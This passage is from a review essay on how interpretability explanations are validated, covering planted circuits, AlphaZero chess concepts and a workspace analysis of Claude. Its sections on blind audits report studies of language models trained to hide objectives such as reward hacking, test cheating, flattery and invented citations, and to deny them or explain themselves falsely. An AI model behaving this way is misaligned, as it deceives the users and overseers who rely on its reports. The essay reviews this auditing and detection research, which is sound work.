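These procedures are all acceptable, but they measure different things, and a team that reports a single number may not have said which procedure it used.

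In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked at how often researchers state such assumptions. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the measure captures the behaviour in question. The GPT-2 results show that patching can activate a dormant pathway.

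They first examined ten papers, which one person coded. None devoted a section to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. None fully tested whether those assumptions held, though three checked them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly about how such scores fail.

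Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than it looks. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract hardly ever shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a score instead.

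The smaller audit did cover the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't claim that they are representative. Their descriptions also contain mistakes, such as saying that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, when the features came from a one-layer transformer. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they do show that some of the field's best-known papers made causal claims without clearly listing the assumptions those claims depend on.

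Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They anticipate the objection that this could become a formality. Even a perfunctory list would help readers notice when several teams rely on the same untested assumption.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that nobody needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics refer to different basic quantities but always predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, choosing between them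 would be equally harmless.

The rival explanations in these experiments often give the same results only on the tests that researchers happened to run, and which one is useful depends on the purpose. The direction in GPT-2's MLP does vary with the order of the names, so it could help someone who wants to read that order from the activations. But it would mislead someone who wanted to remove the information from the model, because replacing the MLP's entire output leaves the task intact. "It predicts and controls" is therefore enough to defend an explanation only when people have specified and tested the predictions and kinds of control they need.

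Another reply is that some rival explanations describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour found by the same strategy, but the neuron with three ranges of activity suggests that some remained. NAND and NOR are incompatible labels for that neuron, yet each is correct for one of the two thresholds that separate its ranges. The description "active in proportion to how many inputs are off" would roughly cover both, but the researchers' search could not return it because they had allowed only logic gates. Similarly, two explanations that place OR in different neurons may both be partly right if both neurons carry the information.

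This reply doesn't cover every case. An untrained language model contains no method for finding the indirect object, at any level of description, yet Sutter and colleagues still found maps that matched it with an algorithm for doing so. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. In the XOR experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

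Researchers can make more progress by looking for an intervention for which the surviving explanations predict different results. For the XOR neuron, one such intervention is pasting its activity on (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1). Once someone has written down both readings, this test takes only one run of the network. In a language model, the difficult part is thinking of the second reading, because researchers who share a framing are likely to think of the same first one.

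## Can explanations be checked against a known answer?

Nobody knows the true mechanism behind most of what a language model does, so researchers usually can't check an explanation against it. But they can build a network whose mechanism they chose, or train a hidden behaviour into one, and ask people or programs that don't know the answer to find it. This complements the null control, because planted mechanisms show how often a method misses structure that is there. Earlier tests on artificial data with known directions found SAEs that reconstructed the data well but missed most of what generated it.

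### Compiling a program into a network

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language limited to operations a transformer can carry out. Some operations change the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns these into MLPs. Others choose which positions to read from and average the values there, and these become attention heads.

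One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP writes 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over every position up to the current one.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP writes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head writes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one for each row of results. We know what the MLP and the head do because someone wrote the program. But unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition, so a method could do well on a compiled network and still fail on a trained one.

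### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, use the compiled network as a template for training a more realistic one. They assign each component of the template to a component of the new network and leave some attention heads unassigned. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

- The new network gives the wrong output on an ordinary input.
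- The two networks give different outputs after the same exchange of activations.
- The output changes when an unassigned component takes its value from another input.

A small example shows why the last penalty is necessary. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is (3x + 2) + u − v, where u and v are unassigned components that both equal x. Normally u and v cancel, so exchanging the assigned component gives the expected result. But exchanging u alone changes the output, so the planted circuit isn't a complete account of the network.

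Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed both exchange tests on every validation input. The full collection has 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

Each circuit discovery method ranked the network's connections, and its score was the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by patching, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown a clear difference between these two methods. EAP, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients, did poorly. A variant called EAP-IG, which combines gradients from several points between the original and patched activations, did about as well as ACDC.

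The planted answer is known to be correct only by the exchange test used in training. When the researchers set components to zero instead of exchanging them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although this method is also unreliable. Several explanations can pass the same exchange test, so a network trained to pass it might still do something inside a component that the program doesn't describe.

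A newer method gets similar results on these networks without intervening. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a regression that keeps only a few connections. On 16 planted circuits and the indirect object task, its circuits were about as close to the correct ones as those from EAP and EAP-IG, with much less computation. This may be due as much to the networks as to the method. In a tiny network that does only one task, components whose activations are correlated are probably part of the same circuit, but in a language model they could be correlated for many other reasons.

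### Testing the score itself

Planted circuits also allow researchers to test the scores that they use when nobody knows the answer. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten planted circuits and four published circuits from pretrained language models. They made damaged copies by replacing some parts of each circuit with parts from outside it, keeping the size the same. Then they calculated two quantities for each circuit:

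faithfulness = −(average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities)

agreement = share of answers on new prompts that match the full model's

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Higher is better for both faithfulness and agreement. If one circuit has higher faithfulness but lower agreement than another, a researcher who chose by faithfulness would pick the worse one.

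How often a damaged copy scored higher than the original circuit depended heavily on the type of ablation. For one planted circuit, when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the damaged copy had higher faithfulness in 71.7% of comparisons. Those copies' rate of agreement with the model's answers was on average 61 percentage points lower than the original's. When the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts instead of zeros, the damaged copy scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons. A circuit can therefore score well because it works well with the replacement values, not because it is the right circuit.

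Agreement doesn't show that a circuit is correct either, since the researchers measured it with the rest of the network ablated. On average, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched or exceeded the planted circuit's agreement in all ten networks. Some of this may be harmless, because Geng and colleagues counted every outgoing connection of a planted component as part of the circuit, so a different set of the same size could contain all the connections that matter. Still, a researcher choosing circuits by agreement would often have rejected the planted one.

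### Agents as circuit explainers

Finding a circuit doesn't show what its components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could work out the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits from InterpBench. The researchers knew each component's role because they could trace it to a variable in the program the circuit implements. They left out the indirect object circuit because an agent might remember it from the literature.

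An agent received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. For each component, it inspected the activations, proposed a role, and coded an experiment to test it. If the experiment refuted the proposal, the agent could propose another, up to three in total. It then gave each component one of five tags, described the component's role in words, and said what the whole network does. Two language models graded the written answers, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

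| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tags are easier to guess than they look. There are 43 attention heads, and 43 components are tagged "aggregator" or "router", so the tags probably follow the type of component. If they do, someone who answered "aggregator" for every head and "mapper" for every MLP would be right 64% of the time, and Qwen-3-Coder did barely better than that.

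On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that followed from what they had observed. They had more trouble testing these proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments were weaker. In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned an experiment that didn't test the part about earlier tokens. The MLP actually checks each token separately against a list of keywords.

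A correct answer doesn't show that the agent got it from the network. When the researchers removed the testing stage, Gemini's success rate at identifying the task fell from 83% to 69%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%. They also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It identified the task as often as their own agent did with the same Claude model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the examples alone. Researchers therefore still need to compare the agent's answers with those it gives without access to the network, even when they know the correct answer.

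### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators look for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. This shows that blinded investigators can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool contributed, and a team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

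Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an agent that can start afresh each time. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways to plant each behaviour, training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it, and two ways to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

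With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had another language model write many fragments of text, which the audited model then continued. SAEs gave little benefit overall. On models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four points.

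Feature labels did help in one case, where a model had learned to be sceptical about AI regulation. The agent found this in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with labels of active SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only used prompts. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. SAE labels correctly mentioned the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

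In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what internal tools reveal from what a model reveals when asked. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as saying yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70. Some copies were trained to explain their actual rule, some to give a false one, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

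When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here, I is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the agent already knows from the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. If the tool only repeats what prompting had revealed, I is zero and so is the gain. A gain of five points requires an I of at least 0.005. A larger I doesn't guarantee a gain, because the agent may fail to use the information.

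Their analysis suggests that most of the tools helped so little because the outputs depended mainly on which facts were in the input, such as the level of oversight, and not on which facts the rule used. A feature could be correctly labeled "low oversight" without showing the auditor whether oversight affected the decision.

### What blinding leaves in place

Auditors who don't know the expected answer can't interpret ambiguous results in its favour or repeat it from a paper. This works only if the set-up contains no clues to the answer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra searches medical prediction models for planted flaws, using a tool that returns each model's predictions. The researchers removed details of the tool's code from its error messages and checked beforehand that all 32 models, flawed and clean, returned output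 in the same form.

Even in a blind audit, the people who plant a behaviour and the people or language models who look for it have similar ideas about what a model might be hiding. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench has a short description that any reader would understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor finds 80% of the mechanisms that have familiar names and none of the others. If 95% of planted mechanisms had familiar names, the auditor would find 76% of the planted mechanisms. If only half the mechanisms from ordinary training had familiar names, the same auditor would find 40% of all the mechanisms from ordinary training, and the blind audit's results would not reveal this drop.

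Auditors may also know that there is something to find. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Researchers can count false alarms if they include clean models, as the clinical study did.

### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

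A method that works on planted mechanisms may still fail on those that ordinary training produces, because people choose the planted ones and tend to make them tidy. Success also depends heavily on how the mechanisms are planted. In AuditBench, average success across tools on the same 14 behaviours ranged from 51.3% for the easiest way of planting and concealing them to 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly reports that, among 163 models with planted biases, the more readily a model put its bias into words, the better an agent was at finding it by prompting (correlation 0.79).

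Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that have little to do with it. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the agent made it write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour developed more gradually.

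Direct comparisons with ordinary language models give further reason for doubt. Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by the same discovery method, ablating with activations from other prompts. The circuit with lower agreement scored higher on faithfulness in 8.7% of pairs from planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained ones. The tasks and models also differed, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

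Khan and colleagues ran their agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one, although Gemini had scored highest on written answers for the planted circuits. Gemini often treated a component as causing the answer because the component's activations were correlated with the answer. Written-answer scores on the planted circuits therefore did not predict which agent would do best here, though ten components are too few for a reliable ranking and the researchers wrote the reference answers themselves after running interventions.

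Defenders of planted tests can reply that failure is still informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover the circuit of a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results on a large language model, and Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their rules. This is plausible when the planted problem is easier in every relevant respect, but sometimes the planted problem is harder in one of them. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because the networks were trained to pass the exchange tests perfectly. They suggest that the small gradients may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

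Researchers can also get a known answer without planting anything, by running an experiment and hiding the result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

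They then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer came from running the edited prompt, so it didn't depend on anyone's explanation. Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words, including SAEs with labelled features. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions for either of the two models studied.

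This comparison of planted and natural behaviour is imperfect because the tasks also differed. An auditor has to think of the hidden behaviour, whereas these predictors only had to judge a suggestion. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and patching, since a predictor that could intervene might have reproduced the experiment. But their examination of one tool's output suggests a more specific problem. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change. When the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly identified one as the cause of the other only 0.6% of the time.

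## Can an explanation be tested where researchers had no theory beforehand?

Planted mechanisms come from ideas people already have. A stricter test uses a concept that a network learned and nobody held beforehand. If researchers extract that concept from the network's activations and use it to predict new cases correctly, prior agreement can't explain the success.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. They think most interpretability research looks for concepts that machines and people share. Their example of something only a machine had learned is move 37 in the second game between Lee Sedol and the Go program AlphaGo. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

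To test an explanation of a surprising move, researchers have to find the concept in the network that led to it, check that people didn't already have that concept, and use it to predict what will happen in new positions. The move alone doesn't show which concept led to it. Chess suits this kind of test because centuries of recorded games give a rough picture of what people know.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

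AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), examined the network for concepts that people already had. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

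The researchers trained linear probes for each concept on positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, but easy to read from the trained one. They also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations using only the difference between the two players' pieces. After 128,000 training steps, the weights for each piece were close to the values chess players conventionally use.

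One of the researchers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He attributed the early improvement to more accurate valuation of the pieces, and later improvements mainly to king safety. These concepts had begun to matter for the network's evaluations in roughly the same order.

AlphaZero's agreement with human players can't come from imitating them, because it was not trained on human games. More likely, certain concepts help in playing chess well, since it is hard to do so without treating a queen as more valuable than a pawn. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the concepts are useful in chess than similar results from a network trained on human games would be.

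However, the researchers had decided in advance which concepts to look for, and probes show only that information is present. They could read Stockfish's "imbalance" concept from the early layers, for example, but it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving by about the tenth of 20 layers. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

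In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish has separate code for following exchanges to the end. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to do some of this looking ahead itself and so computes something slightly different from the human concept.

### Extracting concepts without labels

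Schut and colleagues began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that the concepts they found would be ones it had learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v along which the network's activations are higher throughout the preferred line:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t

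Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and worse lines. Minimising the sum leaves most entries of v at zero. As written, v = 0 would satisfy the condition, so in practice the gap must exceed a positive margin. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids. Other positions that satisfy the condition for v serve as examples of the concept.

The researchers then kept only the concepts that they could teach to a weaker player. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts because they couldn't find a suitable student.

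To check that a concept was new, they tried to rebuild v from directions common in grandmasters' games and from directions common in AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

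A positive novelty score is only indirect evidence that nobody had the concept, because grandmasters may know an idea but seldom get to use it. The comparison also takes place inside a network trained on AlphaZero's games, and that training alone may lead the network to represent those games in more detail.

As a control, the researchers trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The student improved more when trained on a concept's positions, but this was true even when it was tested on random positions. The selected positions may therefore be better teaching material in general, and only part of the gain may be due to the concept.

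### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters first solved the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or gave them a name or description for any concept.

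| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). (The published gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth grandmaster fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been improvements about 5% of the time.

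Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits the reported counts and average has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore at most about three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven calculated from the published figures. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

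The larger problem is that the study has no control group of grandmasters who learned from other AlphaZero positions. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start looking for stranger moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for world champions, who look for unusual ideas all the time. A control matters because the study's student model got better at positions unrelated to the concept it was studying.

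Scoring is another difficulty, because a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave one reply in a well-known opening a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability nearly as high. Many players consider the two replies equally good. A grandmaster could similarly lose a point for a good move that a network from another training run would have chosen. Checking the moves with an unrelated chess program would reduce this risk.

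The individual puzzles are often convincing. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move later allowed White to sacrifice the queen and come out ahead; without it, White would have been losing. Anyone can check this analysis on a board. The connection between this puzzle and the others for the same direction is harder to identify, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear.

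### Known labels and new predictions in biology

Protein models learn from amino acid sequences, and laboratories can test the models' predictions. Two very different kinds of evidence can support a feature label in such a model. The feature may match something biologists have already annotated, or it may lead to a new prediction that someone later confirms.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on p-IgGen, a small model that generates sequences for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to bind foreign molecules. They then looked for features that matched existing annotations. Some of these annotations marked the six stretches of sequence that largely determine what an antibody binds, and others identified the inherited gene segments from which cells assemble the sequence.

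The researchers judged matches by F1, which combines precision and recall. If a share π of the sequences has some property, a feature that is always active gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), and a match had to beat this baseline by at least 0.2. For a property that 20% of sequences have, the baseline is 0.33, so a match needed a score above 0.53. The researchers tried five activity thresholds for each feature and accepted it if any one passed, which made the standard somewhat easier to meet.

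The matching features were active in the expected parts of the sequence, but a good match did not guarantee that steering with the feature would control what the model generated. Features from a different design, the Ordered SAE, steered more reliably but had more complex patterns of activity. A name taken from an annotation may therefore accurately describe when a feature is active but still mislead someone who wants to use the feature to design an antibody.

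The data also partly guarantee the match. A gene segment contributes a recognisable run of amino acids, so a feature labelled with the gene's name may detect only that run. Researchers could test this with artificial sequences that keep the run and change its surroundings, or do the reverse.

A confirmed new prediction would be stronger evidence. Suppose a feature is active at known zinc-binding sites and also in 40 proteins that no database lists as binding zinc. A laboratory could test those 40 proteins and 40 others with similar sequences in which the feature is inactive. If 30 of the first group bind zinc and only four of the second do, biologists' earlier agreement can't explain the difference. The second group needs similar sequences because biologists might otherwise have made the same predictions by comparing the proteins with known zinc-binding proteins.

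This would confirm something about proteins, but it would not show how the network works, because the feature could carry accurate information about zinc that the network never uses. A network may also use a rule that is false in nature. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a scientific model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers should test independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself.

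### When a theory supplies the name

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and began with a theory of the human brain. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run separately and outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers took five properties from this theory and tested for them in Claude.

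They first needed a way to find representations that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h at position t would affect the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" to the activations should make the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of them.

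In most of the experiments, the researchers swapped the directions for two words while the model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, processed a prompt. The table compares each property with a description that doesn't mention a workspace.

| Property from the theory | What happened | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Available for report | After exchanging "soccer" for "rugby", the model says it was thinking of rugby | Word directions affect which words the model outputs |
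| Under deliberate control | While copying a sentence and told to think of citrus fruits, the model has "orange" active | Instructions change which word directions are active |
| Used in reasoning | Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6 | The model works out an unstated step and uses it |
| Usable for many purposes | Exchanging "France" for "China" changes the capital, language and continent | Several computations read the same direction |
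| Selective | Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changes the language the model reports, but it still continues the passage in Spanish | Some tasks depend on the direction and others don't |

The neutral descriptions cover all these results. But the theory led the researchers to predict that directions chosen for their connection with speech would have the other four properties, and this prediction could have failed. The result for report is weaker evidence because the researchers defined the directions by their effects on output.

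The evidence on reasoning includes a good control. The researchers found a direction for each unstated step without using J, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping it worked in 6% of trials.

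The results for general use were weaker. The same exchange produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. This may be because the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or because the method found the wrong directions for them.

The neutral descriptions suggest a simpler account, in which the network stores intermediate results in a common format that later layers can read. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a format would be useful for computation. Workspace theory adds that separate processors compete to enter the workspace, that entry is sudden (called ignition), and that the workspace broadcasts back to the processors through recurrent loops. Gurnee and colleagues found no obviously separate processors, and the broadcast they observed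 happens in a single pass through the network. They saw some competition but don't know whether it resembles ignition. The evidence is therefore weakest for the parts of the theory that distinguish it from the simpler account.

The results on selectivity also risk being circular. The researchers call tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic" and suggest that this independence could define automatic processing in a language model. If it did, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. To keep the claim testable, someone would have to decide beforehand which tasks count as automatic, for example by asking psychologists who don't know the results.

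In another experiment, researchers tested a prediction about training by teaching a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the directions linked to those principles largely reversed the improvement. This supports the claim that the model uses some of the same representations for speech and for deciding what to do, but the simpler account would also lead people to expect that.

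Anthropic published outside commentaries with the paper, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the workspace theory. They say they had several rounds of discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They marked the passages of their commentary that deal with findings made after their first draft. Their questions may have improved the experiments, but a commentary produced this way is not independent confirmation. A team that favours a different theory of conscious access could provide a better check by saying beforehand which results would count against a workspace.

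The name also suggests more to many readers than the researchers claim. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the method to a wider audience, also concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has such experiences. "A set of word directions that many computations read" would describe the measurements without raising the question of experience.

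### Concepts learned from human text

A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many human concepts. This makes agreement hard to interpret, because people would expect a familiar label to fit whether they had tested it carefully or only recognised the subject of the excerpts. Human text shaped both the label and the network's representation. Even if the model has a concept of deception, a particular direction may not represent it.

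Studying networks such as AlphaZero avoids this common cause, but it can't show what a direction in a language model means. To find that out, researchers can look for inputs where the human concept and a plausible alternative give different labels, as "black" and "mine" do in Othello when White is about to move. They can also give the network knowledge that the labeller lacks, as in the experiments with invented people.

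### No list of true features

Nobody has a list of a trained network's true features, so McGrath and colleagues could measure how well 116 of their own concepts fit AlphaZero, but not how many other concepts it uses. Similarly, the J-space's word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations and leave at least 90% undescribed, although variance is a poor guide to importance.

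The best substitute for a list is to measure what an explanation fails to predict. Researchers can randomly sample new inputs and interventions, record the explanation's prediction for each, and publish the failures along with the successes. The failures also show where to look next, as the exchanges involving Black's queen did.

### Words for new concepts

Any description of a new concept has to use words that already have meanings. Schut and colleagues point out that this will always make the concept sound like familiar ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. They roughly describe one of their concepts as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. The basic form of Gurnee and colleagues' method is even more limited, because it can return only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary.

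Researchers can identify a concept by its direction, the rule for deciding when it is present, and a set of examples. At this stage, a number is a safer name than a phrase because people won't use it to guess what the concept means. Schut and colleagues also linked their directions to known concepts in a graph, which showed that one direction was related to White's control of space. A graph like this can help people understand a new concept without equating it with the most similar known one.

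This remedy might not work for every concept, because some might be too complicated for anyone to grasp from examples. Researchers could still use the direction to make predictions, but they would not have an explanation that anyone understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if people could not understand the algorithms that networks learn.

### Testing a concept without a judge

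No expert can say whether a description of a new concept is right. The grandmasters could call an idea interesting or unnatural, but they had no earlier knowledge of the concept to check a description against. Researchers have to test the description by what people can predict using the concept, or by what they can do after learning it.

A better teaching experiment would give half the players concept A and half concept B, then test everyone on both. The part of the gain that is due to concept A would be:

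(gain on A after learning A) − (gain on A after learning B)

If both groups only became more willing to consider strange moves, this difference would be close to zero. The experiment would need more puzzles than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 25% and 47%, each group would need to attempt about 70 puzzles, even if every puzzle counted as an independent trial. Since the difference would probably be smaller, several hundred might be more realistic. World champions may not have time for that many, but strong amateurs could take part if they can learn the concepts.

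### Features that researchers leave out

Most methods discard whatever researchers can't read, name or teach. Fewer than 2% of the candidate directions from AlphaZero were shown to the grandmasters. This filtering is reasonable for finding out whether any new concept exists, but the concepts that pass it are weak evidence of what AlphaZero's concepts are usually like.

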